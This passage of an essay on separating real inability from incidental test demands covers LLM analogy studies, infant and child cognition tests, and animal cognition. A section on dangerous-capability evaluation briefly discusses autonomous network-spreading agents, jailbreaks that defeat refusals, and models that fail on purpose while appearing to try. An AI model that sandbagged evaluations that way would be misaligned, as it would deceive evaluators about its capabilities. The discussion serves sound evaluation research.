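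Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?*, tested the suspected obstacle separately. They gave easy letter puzzles to adults, children aged seven to nine and four language models, first in the Latin alphabet, then in the Greek one and then with a list of symbols. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| | Latin | Greek | Symbols |
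|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88 | 91 | 89 |
| Children | 62 | 66 | 67 |
| GPT-4o | 85 | 63 | 48 |
| Claude 3.5 | 68 | 62 | 46 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79 | 74 | 27 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60 | 39 | 14 |

Stevenson and colleagues then asked the models to name the letter or symbol one or two places before or after another. Claude 3.5 did about equally well in all three alphabets, so trouble reading the list can't explain why its puzzle score fell from 68% to 46%. It might explain Llama's difficulty with the symbol puzzles, because Llama had trouble with the symbols in both tasks. When tested on each rule separately, all four models could apply a rule such as "repeat the last letter" to the symbols, but they struggled with most rules that depended on the order of the list. The researchers also capped the models' answers at ten tokens, which left no room for written reasoning.

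Lewis and Mitchell are right that these models were less robust than people, even eight-year-olds. But the drop in scores doesn't show that the models can't reason by analogy, as Webb and colleagues rightly point out, since the models could apply some rules to a new alphabet. Still, the evidence that counting was the obstacle is weak. Millière and Rathkopf side with Webb and colleagues, arguing that people also have to keep track of how many steps to take along the list. That is plausible for Hodel and West's steps of two letters, but much less so when the answer is the next letter.

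Part of the dispute is about what counts as analogy. Webb and colleagues treat analogy as finding a relation and applying it elsewhere, so they consider locating letters in a list a separate skill. Lewis and Mitchell think that understanding what "next" means in a new alphabet is the kind of abstraction the puzzles should test. On their view, this demand isn't auxiliary, and no experiment on counting could show that it is.

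To help identify the obstacle, a tester could give the model the same puzzles under four conditions, varying whether it can use code and whether it has room for written reasoning. If written reasoning alone closed the gap, the obstacle was a limit on computation. If only code closed it, the obstacle was probably finding each letter's position. A simpler test would print each letter's position next to it in the prompt, which removes the need to count and changes little else.

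Looking inside the network could also help. Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, studied small models that had to pick up rules such as "the third word repeats the first" from examples. After one example, Gemma 2 2B followed this rule only 17% of the time. Wessel then copied the activity of a few components from a ten-example run into the one-example run, which raised accuracy to 88%. The components that apply the rule therefore seem to work before the model can use them reliably.

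The copied activity may have contained the answer, since copying only the components that fetch the final word raised accuracy to 67%. But Wessel also copied activity in the components that work out the rule, taking it from a run with entirely different words. About two-thirds of those components' effect remained, which a copied answer can't explain. The same experiment on altered alphabets might show whether a model had worked out the analogy and then failed to find the letter.

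### How the threat model settles the construct

Evaluators of dangerous capabilities have less freedom than psychologists studying analogy to decide what their tests should measure, because that decision should follow from a threat model, which describes who might cause harm, by what route and with what resources. If every realistic attacker can give the model a Python interpreter, it doesn't matter whether the model can count without one. Webb and colleagues' version with code would then be the right test, whether or not it measures analogy.

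Whether a demand is auxiliary depends on the threat being evaluated. Suppose an agent finds a security hole but writes its command in the wrong format, so the scaffold never runs it. If the threat is a skilled hacker who asks a model for advice, tool syntax is auxiliary, because the hacker can type the command. If the threat is an agent that spreads through networks without human help, using tools is part of the construct, because the agent has to issue working commands itself. The format that the evaluator's scaffold expects is still auxiliary, since attackers would build a scaffold that suits their model. But learning to use an unfamiliar program on the victim's network is part of the construct, because nobody will have adapted that program for the agent.

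Whether coherence over a long task is an auxiliary demand also depends on the threat model. Suppose a model makes a fatal mistake on 1% of its steps and an attack takes 200 steps. Working alone, it will finish about 13% of the time. If a person checks the work every 20 steps and reruns any part that went wrong, each part will succeed about 82% of the time and the attack will almost always be finished eventually. Losing coherence is therefore an auxiliary problem for an attacker who can supervise the model this way, but a real limit in a threat model where the agent runs unattended for days. It may also be a real limit under supervision if the first mistake sets off an alarm, because the attacker can't then rerun the failed part.

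Giving up early is usually an auxiliary failure, even when the threat is an autonomous agent, because whoever launches the agent can add a line to the scaffold that tells it to continue whenever it stops. METR calls easily fixed failures that don't reflect a real limit of the model "spurious failures." An agent that stops because it has run out of ideas is an exception. Evaluators can check for this by making the agent continue. If it then solves the task, stopping was the obstacle. If it repeats the same failed commands until the budget runs out, it had probably run out of ideas.

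Whether a limit on computation is fair also depends on the threat model. Harder problems need more computation, so the limit can only be judged against how much the attacker could use.

Evaluators could use the label "auxiliary" to dismiss results they dislike, by saying after the test that the help was unrealistic if the score was high, or that the obstacle was unrealistic if it was low. The best protection is to write down the threat model, and the demands that count as auxiliary under it, before running the test. Evaluators who take several threat models seriously need to decide which demands are auxiliary under each one.

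### Refusals and deliberate failures

In a demand failure, the model attempts the task but something incidental stops it, whereas a model that refuses doesn't attempt the task. Millière and Rathkopf would probably class both as auxiliary factors, since they mention that an animal may fail to remove a mark it sees on itself in a mirror because it doesn't care about the mark. For safety testing, it is better to distinguish demand failures from refusals.

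One reason to separate refusals from difficulties with the answer format is that they need different remedies. A clearer format won't help with a model that declines to answer, but further training that removes the refusals may. Another reason is the risk of counting the same protection twice. A developer might argue that a model is safe because it scored low on a cyber test and also because it refuses to help with attacks. If the score was low because the model refused, both arguments depend on the refusals, and a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around them) would defeat both.

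A model may also do badly on purpose while appearing to try. Removing auxiliary demands from the test won't reliably expose this, because the model can fail the version without them too.

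## How developmental psychologists detect competence that a test hides

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget devised many of the best-known tests of what young children understand, and young children fail a lot of them. Gelman (1978) wrote in *Cognitive Development* that, judged by those tests, a child of five or younger is "remarkably inept". Piaget mostly concluded that the children lacked the concept he was testing. Later psychologists changed his tests to remove one obstacle at a time and found that younger children often did better. It was harder to show that the easier tests still measured the same ability.

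### Hidden objects

Piaget wanted to know when babies grasp object permanence, the idea that objects go on existing out of sight. He hid a toy and watched whether the baby looked for it. Young babies don't look. Babies between about 8 and 12 months do, but if they have found the toy several times at place A and then watch the experimenter hide it at place B, they often reach for A again. Piaget saw this "A-not-B error" as a sign that they had not fully grasped object permanence.

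According to *Executive functioning in the first 24 months* (2026), the search also requires the baby to remember where the toy went and to hold back a reach that has just worked several times. *Investigating the social environment of the A‐not‐B search task* describes two studies that tested the memory explanation by varying how long the baby had to wait before searching. Harris found that 10-month-olds made more errors after a five-second delay than with no delay. Adele Diamond also found that babies did better with no delay, and that older babies could cope with longer delays before they started making mistakes. Piaget's explanation doesn't easily account for these results, because a wait of a few seconds shouldn't change what a baby knows about objects. Diamond proposed that the babies had to keep B in mind and suppress the old reach, and couldn't yet do both for long.

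*Embodied Cognition is Not What you Think it is* describes experiments by Smith and colleagues in which babies made the same error when there was no toy at all. Even two-year-olds made it when the reach was more complicated. A habit of reaching can cause the error without any confusion about objects. The error is therefore poor evidence that babies lack object permanence, though this doesn't show that they have it.

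To get positive evidence that babies remember hidden objects, Renée Baillargeon, Elizabeth Spelke and Stanley Wasserman used a test that didn't require reaching. In their 1985 study, five-month-olds watched a screen swing back and forth through 180 degrees, like a drawbridge, until they lost interest. The experimenters then put a box in its path, where the rising screen would hide it. Sometimes the screen stopped when it reached the box, and sometimes it swung all the way over, as if the box had gone. The babies looked longer at the full swing, although they had already seen that movement many times. The researchers concluded that the babies remembered the box and were surprised. Sceptics replied that babies might simply like watching a screen move further.

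Five-month-olds don't search for hidden toys, even though looking studies suggest that young babies can keep a hidden object in mind. Setoh, Scott and Baillargeon (2016), in *Two-and-a-half-year-olds succeed at a traditional false-belief task*, describe an explanation based on testing each part of the search separately. Other studies show that young babies can carry out a two-step action to get a toy they can see. They fail when they have to keep the toy in mind and carry out the action at the same time. Setoh and colleagues write that infancy researchers eventually agreed on this explanation, though Baillargeon is not a neutral judge of that debate.

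### Number

In Piaget's number test, the experimenter sets out two matching rows of counters and asks the child whether they have the same number. Once the child agrees that they do, the experimenter spreads out one row and asks again. Children under about six or seven often say the longer row now has more. Piaget thought they judged by appearance and did not yet understand conservation, the principle that rearranging things doesn't change how many there are.

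But an adult who deliberately moves the counters and then repeats the question seems to be asking about the change. A child might also take the repetition as a hint that the first answer was wrong. In 1974, Rose and Blank tested this by asking the question only once, after the rearrangement, and changing nothing else, and six-year-olds made fewer mistakes (Bryant, 2011).

In the same year, James McGarrigle and Margaret Donaldson kept both questions but changed who moved the counters. They tested 80 children in Edinburgh, the youngest aged four years and two months, according to the study guide Vaia. In one condition, the experimenter rearranged a row on purpose, as in Piaget's test. In the other, a "naughty" teddy bear came out of its box and messed up the row. In a version from JoVE, which publishes filmed experiments, the experimenter warns the child beforehand that the bear likes to spoil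 the game. Because the bear has its own reason for moving the counters, the child has less reason to think that the second question is about the move. More children said that the rows were still equal when the bear was to blame. *Pragmatics in the False-Belief Task* describes this as a good example of removing a misleading cue while leaving the questions and the counters unchanged.

The bear may have made the test too easy, though. A child who treats the bear's mischief as a joke might say "the same" without thinking about number. To check, the experimenter could have the bear steal a counter. A child who understands conservation should now say that the rows differ in number, while a child who ignores what the bear does will still say that they are equal. Any test with fewer demands needs a control like this one that a child can't pass without the ability being tested.

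The bear also leaves another demand in place. A longer row usually does contain more things, so the child has to suppress a rule that works most of the time. *Inhibitory control and visuo-spatial reversibility in Piaget's seminal number conservation task* describes an experiment on whether even adults have to suppress it. This demand is less clearly incidental. A large part of understanding conservation is knowing that length doesn't matter when nobody has added or removed a counter, so a test that never set length against number would hardly test conservation.

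### False beliefs

In a test that Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published in 1983, children hear a story about a boy named Maxi, who puts his chocolate in a cupboard and goes out to play. While he is away, his mother moves it to a drawer. The experimenter then asks where Maxi will look for the chocolate when he comes back. Four- and five-year-olds often say the cupboard, while most three-year-olds say the drawer. Versions of this test became the standard way to find out whether children understand that people can have false beliefs.

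*Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development* (Wellman, Cross and Watson, 2001) found that children aged 30 months gave the wrong answer more than 80% of the time. Guessing would make them wrong only half the time, so they were not just guessing. They may think that Maxi knows whatever they know, or they may know what Maxi thinks but be unable to stop themselves from pointing to the chocolate.

Onishi and Baillargeon (2005), in *Do 15-Month-Old Infants Understand False Beliefs?*, removed the question and the pointing. Babies watched an actor hide a toy slice of watermelon in a green box and later reach into that box twice more. One of four things then happened:

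| What the baby saw | Where the actor thought the toy was | Where it was |
|---|---|---|
| The actor watched the yellow box move and return | Green box | Green box |
| The actor watched the toy move to the yellow box | Yellow box | Yellow box |
| The toy moved to the yellow box behind the actor's back | Green box | Yellow box |
| The actor watched the toy move to the yellow box, but missed it moving back | Yellow box | Green box |

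Finally, the actor reached into one of the boxes and paused. In all four conditions, babies looked longer when she reached into the box where she should not have expected the toy to be. Together, these results rule out several simpler explanations. Babies who expected her to go wherever the toy was would have shown the opposite pattern in the last two rows, and babies who expected her to keep reaching into the green box would have shown it in the second and fourth.

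The simpler rule that people look for things where they last saw them still fits all four conditions, and a baby could learn it from experience without any idea of what a belief is. Onishi and Baillargeon gave two reasons for preferring their own explanation. Their theoretical reason, that children are born with a system for interpreting behaviour in terms of mental states, assumes much of what is in dispute. Their other reason was that babies in further experiments had correctly predicted where an actor would search even when she had to work out the toy's location from clues. Perner and Ted Ruffman argued that the evidence from four-year-olds was convincing only because it came from many different situations. In response, Scott and Baillargeon (2009) extended the work to 18-month-olds and to false beliefs about what an object is.

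Setoh and colleagues returned to the standard question but made it easier to answer. They read a picture book to toddlers aged about two and a half. In the story, Emma puts an apple in one of two containers and goes outside, and her brother Ethan finds the apple and takes it away. The toddler then sees pictures of both containers and has to point to where Emma will look. The toddler has no strong urge to point to the apple, because they don't know where it is.

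Earlier experiments had tried this with children of three and under, who had only risen from below chance to chance. Setoh and colleagues suspected that the toddlers were still struggling to interpret the question and choose a picture, so they added practice. Twice during the story, the toddler saw two pictures, such as an apple and a banana, and had to answer a question like "Where is Emma's apple?" The practice gave no information about what Emma believed. The other experiments weakened the practice or restored the urge to point to the apple:

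| | Practice | What Ethan did with the apple | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | Two questions, two pictures each | Took it away | 25 of 32 (78%) |
| Experiment 2 | Two questions, one picture each | Took it away | 19 of 32 (59%) |
| Experiment 3 | One question | Took it away | 19 of 32 (59%) |
| Follow-up | No questions | Took it away | 9 of 16 (56%) |
| Experiment 4 | Two questions, two pictures each | Moved it to the other container | 7 of 32 (22%) |

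Ethan's choice clearly mattered, since the score fell from 78% to 22% when the toddlers knew where the apple was. The evidence that the practice helped is much weaker. Toddlers scored above chance in Experiment 1 but not in Experiment 2, but the difference between 25 and 19 out of 32 could easily be luck (p ≈ 0.18 on Fisher's exact test). Among the older toddlers, 12 of 16 succeeded in Experiment 1, compared with 10 of 16 who had the same pictures but only one practice question, so the argument that they needed both practice questions rests partly on a difference of two children.

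A bigger problem is that a toddler who knows nothing about beliefs could point to the last place the apple was. This rule gives the right answer in Experiment 1 and the wrong one in Experiment 4, which matches the results. Practice would help this toddler too, because following the rule also requires understanding the question and choosing a picture. A good control would have Ethan move the apple to the other container and then take it away. The apple would still be missing, but the last place it had been would be the wrong answer. None of the experiments included this control.

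*Are the classic false belief tasks cursed?* offers a different explanation for Experiment 4, the "curse of knowledge", in which toddlers who know where the apple is can't yet see that Emma doesn't. Setoh and colleagues think the toddler understands what Emma believes but points to the wrong container anyway. If the curse explains the failure, the toddler is wrong about what Emma believes, which is harder to call an incidental difficulty.

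### Whether easier tests remove the age difference

Wellman and colleagues' meta-analysis pooled 591 test conditions from 77 reports to see whether easier false-belief tests revealed an ability children already had. Four changes to the test each roughly doubled the odds of a right answer: telling the child that someone moved the chocolate to trick Maxi, letting the child help move it, getting rid of the chocolate, and stating or drawing what Maxi thought. Doubling the odds would raise a 50% chance of a right answer to 67%.

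Wellman and colleagues argued that better scores on an easier test are not enough to show that the standard test hides an ability young children already have. The easier test should also help younger children more than older ones, and it should bring the younger children above chance, because a child who moves from mostly wrong to half right may merely have stopped being misled and started guessing. The youngest children should score above chance too, not only those who were about to pass the standard test anyway.

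The results met none of these conditions. The four changes helped children of all ages by about the same amount. Children normally began to beat chance at about 48 months, and when Wellman and colleagues used a statistical model to combine the three changes that mattered most, that age fell only to about 40 months. The effect of one other change did depend on age. Asking where Maxi would look *first* or *when he comes back* helped older children but not younger ones, the reverse of what we would expect if younger children already had the ability.

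Two sets of results in the meta-analysis did show very young children doing well, with more than 85% correct at 30 and 36 months. Both came from a study in which Cookie Monster announces, "I think my cookie is in the red box," and the experimenter immediately asks where he thinks his cookie is. A child can pass by repeating what he said, so passing a test like this is much less informative than failing it. In a similar study by Flavell and colleagues, three-year-olds knew that a hidden cup was blue and heard a woman say that she thought it was white. When the experimenter asked what colour she thought it was, they tended to say blue, although they only had to repeat her words.

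Scholl and Leslie (2001) replied in *Minds, Modules, and Meta‐Analysis* that the meta-analysis was useful but gave no new information about the mechanisms behind the change. Children's self-control and memory also improve rapidly between three and five, so both sides would expect an age difference. If a change to the test removes half of the difficulty, the rest may still be too much for the youngest children.

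This is a fair point, but someone could make it after any failure, however easy the test. It is worth little unless researchers name the remaining obstacle in advance and predict that young children will beat chance without it. Setoh and colleagues did this, so their experiment matters despite its weaknesses. *Are the classic false belief tasks cursed?* also reports that young children pass as often as older ones when a test doesn't require them to overcome the curse of knowledge. If both groups did better than guessing, this is the kind of interaction with age that Wellman and colleagues looked for.

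Whether younger children benefit more also depends on whether the benefit is measured in odds or percentages. Wellman and colleagues compared odds, so a change that doubles every child's odds of answering correctly would count as helping all children equally. In percentages, the same change could take a younger child from 20% to 33% and an older child from 90% to 95%, so the younger child gains more. This weakens their first objection but not their second, since 33% is still below chance.

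Researchers can also measure the suspected obstacle separately. If poor self-control hides children's understanding, children with better self-control should do better on false-belief tests. Devine and Hughes, in *Relations between false belief understanding and executive function in early childhood*, combined 102 studies of 9,994 children aged three to six and found a moderate association between false-belief scores and executive function, a group of skills that includes self-control. But the association would also exist if children needed these skills to learn about beliefs in the first place. Setoh and colleagues acknowledge that some groups of young children with unusually good self-control, such as Chinese preschoolers, still score no better than chance on the standard test. They reply that the test makes other demands too, and cite a study in which Chinese children's scores depended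 on working memory.

Some task demands affect older children more than younger ones. From about four, children start to fail a version of the test in which Maxi sees his chocolate being moved and so has a true belief. *How do children overcome their pragmatic performance problems* attributes this to the strangeness of the question. Everyone present knows the answer and knows that the others know it, so an older child may look for a hidden meaning. *Why Do Children From Age 4 Fail True Belief Tasks?* (2025) describes an experiment in which the difficulty disappeared when the tester first said, "I'll ask you a baby question". A three-year-old who always points to the chocolate will pass the true-belief version without understanding beliefs, and may outscore a five-year-old who does understand them.

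### Replication, and what a look means

Much of the evidence for early understanding comes from where babies look, often in small samples. Onishi and Baillargeon tested 56 babies, only seven for each combination of belief and reach. In 2015, researchers founded the ManyBabies consortium to repeat infant experiments in many laboratories at once, and more than 800 researchers have joined it. According to *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds* (2026), some of the findings the consortium has tested replicated well and others did not, and larger samples alone can't fix the limitations of current methods.

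The best-documented replication problem in infant false-belief research concerns a 2007 experiment by Southgate, Senju and Csibra. They tracked the eyes of 25-month-olds to see whether, before an actor moved, the children looked towards the place where she would mistakenly search. Schuwerk, Priewasser and colleagues (2018), in *The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity*, failed to reproduce the result with 48 children aged two to three, and again with 78 children aged 25 months. Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021), in *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, also failed to reproduce it with 160 toddlers in two laboratories, although two of the original researchers took part and the team followed the original procedure as closely as possible.

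However, only about half of the toddlers in Kampis and colleagues' study looked to the right place even when they didn't have to consider what the actor believed. If toddlers don't anticipate her movements in this easy case, where they look in the hard one can't show whether they understand her mistake. The failed replications therefore remove an important piece of evidence for early understanding, but they aren't evidence that toddlers lack it. They also don't directly refute Onishi and Baillargeon, who measured how long babies looked after the actor had reached.

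Kulke, Wübker and Rakoczy (2019), in *Is implicit Theory of Mind real but hard to detect?*, raised the same problem about adults. In a growing number of studies, adults' eye movements have also failed to show the expected pattern. Adults understand false beliefs, so these failures can't mean that they lack the concept. Either adults don't track other people's beliefs automatically, or the eye-tracking tests are bad at detecting that they do.

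A test that looks simpler can also be harder. *Actions do not speak louder than words* describes failed attempts to replicate the results of a game in which an adult with a false belief points to one box and the child has to choose the other. The game was supposed to be easier than answering a question, but children aged three to four and a half did worse on it than on the standard tests. One likely reason is that young children find it very hard not to follow a pointing finger, even when they know the person pointing is wrong.

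Researchers have also made an easy test harder. In *Processing Demands Impact 3-Year-Olds’ Performance in a Spontaneous-Response Task*, three-year-olds heard a false-belief story while looking at pictures. Some heard a version with more ambiguous wording, which affected where they looked. This supports the idea that incidental demands matter even when nobody asks the child a question, and it may help explain why the results of looking studies conflict.

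If different tests measure one ability, the same children should tend to do well on all of them. If two tests share an obstacle, scores on one should help predict scores on the other. *Eighteen-month-olds’ memory interference and distraction in a modified A-not-B task* reports no relationship between 18-month-olds' scores on a version of Piaget's search task and where they looked in a false-belief test. This may mean that looking requires less self-control than reaching or answering, as supporters of looking tests claim. But noisy measurements would also produce this result, which is hard to interpret until researchers show that each test gives similar scores when the same child takes it twice.

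Some psychologists think babies have only a minimal ability to track what other people have seen, and develop a full understanding of beliefs at around four. If so, the looking studies measure something weaker than the standard test, and babies' success in them would not show that the standard test is unfair to three-year-olds. The result from Setoh and colleagues is harder to reconcile with this view, because their toddlers answered the standard question. But it counts against the view only if the toddlers were thinking about Emma's belief, and they could have passed by pointing to the last place they knew the apple had been.

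## How animal researchers rule out unfair tests

Researchers who study fish or pigeons can't put questions to their subjects in words, as Setoh and colleagues did with toddlers, and these animals also see, move and get hungry in ways that people don't. In 1965, the psychologist M. E. Bitterman was trying to explain why fish did badly at reversal learning, a task in which an experimenter rewards an animal for choosing one of two options, then for choosing the other, and keeps switching. Rats get better at adjusting to each switch, but the fish didn't improve. *Are There Differences in “Intelligence” Between Nonhuman Species?* (Colombo and Scarf, 2020) quotes Bitterman's warning that the cause might be a "contextual variable", such as hunger, the attractiveness of the reward, or the demands on the animal's senses and movements, rather than the lack of an ability that rats have.

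### Varying the conditions

Nobody knows how to make a fish exactly as hungry as a rat, so in Bitterman's method, which he called control by systematic variation, the experimenter tests the fish at several levels of hunger. If the fish doesn't improve at any of them, hunger is an unlikely explanation, and the experimenter can go on to vary the reward, the signals and the response the fish has to make. The more of these changes the failure persists through, the better the evidence that the fish lacks the ability.

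Experiments on whether pigeons understand sameness proceeded in a similar way. A pigeon sees a sample picture, such as a circle, and gets food for pecking whichever of two other pictures matches it. Because a pigeon could pass by memorising which side to peck for each layout, researchers then switch to pictures it has never seen. Chimpanzees and monkeys do well with the new pictures. In the early experiments, pigeons mostly didn't, or their success had simpler explanations.

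Researchers then varied how many times the pigeon had to peck the sample before the two choices appeared. Pigeons that pecked once or not at all failed with new pictures, while those that pecked 10 or 20 times did well. Another team required 20 pecks and was surprised when its pigeons failed. It had trained them with two pictures, which can form only four layouts, while the first team had used three, whose twelve possible layouts are harder to memorise. With three pictures and 20 pecks, the second team's pigeons did as well as monkeys in a similar experiment and, like the monkeys, failed when both new pictures were shapes.

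These changes affected the birds' training as well as the final test, so although the results show that pigeons can learn a general rule about sameness, the pigeons in the earlier experiments may not have learned one. Fine-tuning a language model raises the same difficulty.

### Macphail's null hypothesis

In the 1980s, the psychologist Euan Macphail used contextual variables to defend the null hypothesis that non-human vertebrates don't differ in intelligence. Whenever one species solved a problem and another didn't, he argued that the difference might come from their senses, their motivation or something else unrelated to intelligence. Other scientists mostly disliked the idea. In *The Comparative Psychology of Intelligence*, Colombo, Scarf and Zentall (2021) quote two critics who called it "the epitaph on the head stone of comparative cognition".

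The main problem with Macphail's argument is that no result can refute it. He admitted that there is no finite list of contextual variables, so a defender can always suggest one that nobody has tested. *Macphail (1987) Revisited*, which is sympathetic to the hypothesis, concedes that it may be impossible to disprove. The same objection applies to anyone who blames the test every time an AI model fails.

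But researchers have sometimes been right to keep looking for problems with the test. In one kind of experiment, pigeons learn to choose picture B after seeing picture A. The experimenter then shows them B first and checks whether they choose A. Pigeons usually failed. One team suspected that they were confused by seeing B where they had only ever seen A, so it trained pigeons with the pictures in many different positions. Those pigeons still failed, and it would have been reasonable to conclude that pigeons couldn't do the task. Then other researchers noticed that B had also never come first during training. They gave pigeons extra training in which every picture could come first or second, and those pigeons passed.

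Colombo and Scarf accept half of Macphail's hypothesis. They think the species they reviewed have the same basic abilities but differ in how much researchers have to adjust the conditions before those abilities appear. A monkey learns the matching rule with two pictures and a single response, while a pigeon needs three pictures and many pecks. That is a real difference, even if pigeons can eventually do the task. Bastos and Taylor (2020), in *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence*, go further, arguing from studies of birds that intelligence does vary between species.

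Researchers can make a claim of inability testable by comparing how the same species does on different kinds of task. *Arthropod Intelligence?* mentions tasks in which animals sort pictures into categories. Non-human primates learn faster when they can sort by a single feature and ignore the rest, but pigeons don't. A hungry or short-sighted pigeon should do worse at both kinds of sorting, so hunger or bad eyesight can't easily explain why pigeons gain nothing from the simpler rule. A critic could still propose a contextual variable that affects only one kind of sorting, but would have to name it.

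### What chimpanzees know about seeing

The best-known dispute over an unfair animal test is about whether chimpanzees understand that others can see. In *The Minds of Humans and Apes Are Different Outcomes*, Povinelli (2001) describes experiments he began with Timothy Eddy. Seven young chimpanzees learned to beg for food by reaching towards a person through a hole in a clear panel. They then had to choose between two people, only one of whom could see them.

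Eight of the ten trials in each session were easy ones with only one person present. The chimpanzees reached through the right hole in 98% of these, so they understood the procedure and wanted the food. But when one of two people had a bucket over their head, wore a blindfold or covered their eyes with their hands, the chimpanzees chose at random. They chose correctly when one person faced them and the other faced away, but chose at random again when both people faced away and one looked back over her shoulder.

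The chimpanzees improved with practice, but Povinelli suspected that they had only learned rules. They seemed to choose first by whether a person's body faced them, then by whether her face was visible, and then by whether her eyes were visible. He tested this by having them choose between a person looking over her shoulder and a person who faced forward with her eyes closed. If they were following these rules, they would choose the person who couldn't see them, and they did so on every trial.

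Povinelli also gave several versions of the test to children aged two to four, and most did well from the first trial. This was a positive control, a check that the procedure can detect the ability in subjects known to have it. But it only shows that the procedure works for children, who often ask human adults for things.

Chimpanzees rarely give each other food they could keep for themselves, so Hare, Call and Tomasello (2001) suggested in *Do chimpanzees know what conspecifics know?* that a person offering food might make little sense to a chimpanzee. Kaminski, Call and Tomasello (2008) repeat a related point, that almost all the negative results came from tests that required cooperative communication with humans, whereas many of the promising reports from the wild involved chimpanzees competing with one another.

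Hare, Call and colleagues (2000), in *Chimpanzees know what conspecifics do and do not see*, had chimpanzees compete for food instead of begging for it. They put a low-ranking chimpanzee and a dominant one on opposite sides of an enclosure containing two pieces of food. Dominant chimpanzees took nearly all the food they could see and reach. In the most important condition, both animals could see one piece, but a barrier hid the other from the dominant one. The low-ranking animal usually went for the hidden piece. On some trials it had to choose before the dominant animal came in, so it couldn't just take whatever its rival left.

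In the follow-up, Hare and colleagues tested whether chimpanzees also kept track of what a rival had seen earlier. Low-ranking animals got more of the food when the dominant one hadn't watched the experimenter hide it, or had missed the experimenter moving it. But in another experiment, when low-ranking animals had to choose between a piece that the dominant one had seen hidden and a piece that it hadn't, they showed no consistent preference. The researchers thought they probably failed because the competition had changed, not because they lacked understanding. That may be right, but explanations of this kind make Macphail's hypothesis hard to refute.

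Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli (2002), in *Do Chimpanzees Know What Each Other See?*, tried to replicate the food competition with seven chimpanzees. The low-ranking animals again ended up with more of the hidden food, but mainly because their rivals took the visible piece. Which piece they reached for first is better evidence of what they understood. These are the numbers of pairs in which the low-ranking animal favoured each piece:

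| | Hidden piece | Visible piece | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| First barrier test | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| Second barrier test | 6 | 3 | 10 |
| Third barrier test | 6 | 5 | 8 |

The totals are 16 for the hidden piece and 16 for the visible one, with no sign of the preference that Hare and colleagues had found. Even the chimpanzees that tended to approach the hidden piece first did so whether or not the barrier blocked the rival's view. The same few animals appear in many pairs, so the 57 results aren't independent.

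But the enclosure was smaller than the original, and the pieces of food were closer together. Braeuer, Call and Tomasello (2007), in *Chimpanzees really know what others can see in a competitive situation*, found the preference for hidden food again, but only in some spatial arrangements. They suggested that the layout affects how intense the competition is, and that some layouts allow chimpanzees to do well without considering what the rival sees. They tested the effect of the layout directly, which is better than blaming the enclosure after the fact.

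Chimpanzees can therefore take account of what a rival sees in at least some situations, but it is less clear how they do it. A chimpanzee might understand that its rival can't see the food, or it might have learned that dominant animals don't go for food behind barriers. Researchers can't use the begging results to tell which explanation is right, because a chimpanzee could understand seeing and still not understand why a person would hand it a banana.

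### Traps and mirrors

In the trap-tube problem, food lies inside a clear horizontal tube with a hole in the bottom. The animal has to push the food out with a stick, and if it pushes the wrong way, the food falls into a trap. *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Flexible Tool Use in Great Apes* (Völter and Call, 2014) describes two studies in which only 5 of 12 chimpanzees learned the solution. Researchers had used the problem to test whether animals understand cause and effect, but the animals also have to control the stick while watching the food and the trap.

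Seed, Call and colleagues (2009), in *Chimpanzees Solve the Trap Problem When the Confound of Tool-Use is Removed*, built a version of the trap problem that didn't require a stick. All eight chimpanzees learned to avoid the trap, in 40 to 100 trials. The researchers then gave a new trap problem to 15 chimpanzees, seven of which had practised on the earlier one. About half of each group had to use a tool. Both practice and the absence of a tool helped. But Völter and Call point out that only one of the eight chimpanzees without practice solved the new problem, so the experiment provides little evidence about how the tool affected them.

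Völter and Call tested inexperienced apes with a maze in which traps blocked some of the gaps. Eleven apes moved the food with their fingers and got it out on the first attempt 41.5% of the time. Ten apes had to use a stick and succeeded 29.2% of the time, not significantly better than the 25% expected by chance.

Using fingers might have made the maze easier for any animal, including one that didn't understand traps. To check, Völter and Call let a third group use their fingers but hid the traps and marked their positions with coloured markers. These apes did about as badly as the ones with sticks. Fingers helped only when the apes could see how the traps worked, which suggests that the easier version still tested some understanding of cause and effect.

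In a later experiment, apes that had already learned to avoid the traps with their fingers had no particular trouble when they switched to a stick. The stick therefore seems to have stopped beginners from *learning* about the traps, rather than from using what they already knew. A chimpanzee that failed the original tube may never have worked out the solution, although it could have done so without the stick.

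Animals can fail a tool task for reasons other than having to use a tool. *Task constraints mask great apes' ability to solve the trap table* (2008) describes a test with two rakes, each already placed behind a piece of food, where one of the pieces would fall into a trap if pulled. Apes did no better than chance when they had to choose between the rakes. When they had a single tool and could choose where to put it, about 80% of them succeeded on the first attempt. They used a tool in both versions, so the arrangement of the choice must have mattered.

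An animal may fail a test because the equipment is the wrong size. In the mirror test, an experimenter marks an animal where it can see the mark only in a mirror, then watches whether it uses the reflection to touch the mark on its own body. In an early study, elephants failed with a fairly small mirror that they couldn't reach. In 2006, Joshua Plotnik, Frans de Waal and Diana Reiss gave three Asian elephants at the Bronx Zoo a sturdy mirror 2.5 metres square, which they could touch and try to look behind. One elephant, Happy, repeatedly touched a white cross on her head.

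If Happy recognised herself, the early failures are poor evidence that elephants as a species can't. We can't tell whether the other two recognised themselves, because elephants regularly cover themselves in mud and dust and may not care about a bit of paint.

### Same test or fair test

A species-fair comparison tries to give each species an equally good chance to show an ability, which often means using different tests. An elephant needs a larger mirror than a chimpanzee, and a pigeon may need to peck a picture 20 times to pay enough attention to it. Zhou and Firestone took the opposite approach with image classifiers, making people choose from the same restricted labels as the machines. Both methods can work, but adjusting a test for only one subject makes the comparison harder to interpret.

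Critics such as the primatologist Christophe Boesch have complained that comparisons between apes and children are often unequal. A child usually meets an experimenter of the same species, often with a parent nearby. A captive ape may face the experimenter through bars or a window, and may have grown up with far less to explore. If the ape does worse, the experimenter can't tell how much of the difference is due to species.

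Comparing groups of the same species helps show how large such effects can be. *Comparing the Performances of Apes* describes a test in which an ape has to spit water into a tube to float a peanut up from the bottom. None of the chimpanzees in Leipzig solved it at first, while 5 of 24 at the Ngamba sanctuary did. The difference disappeared when the Leipzig chimpanzees got a new water dispenser. They may have been so used to drinking from the old one that they didn't think of using its water for anything else.

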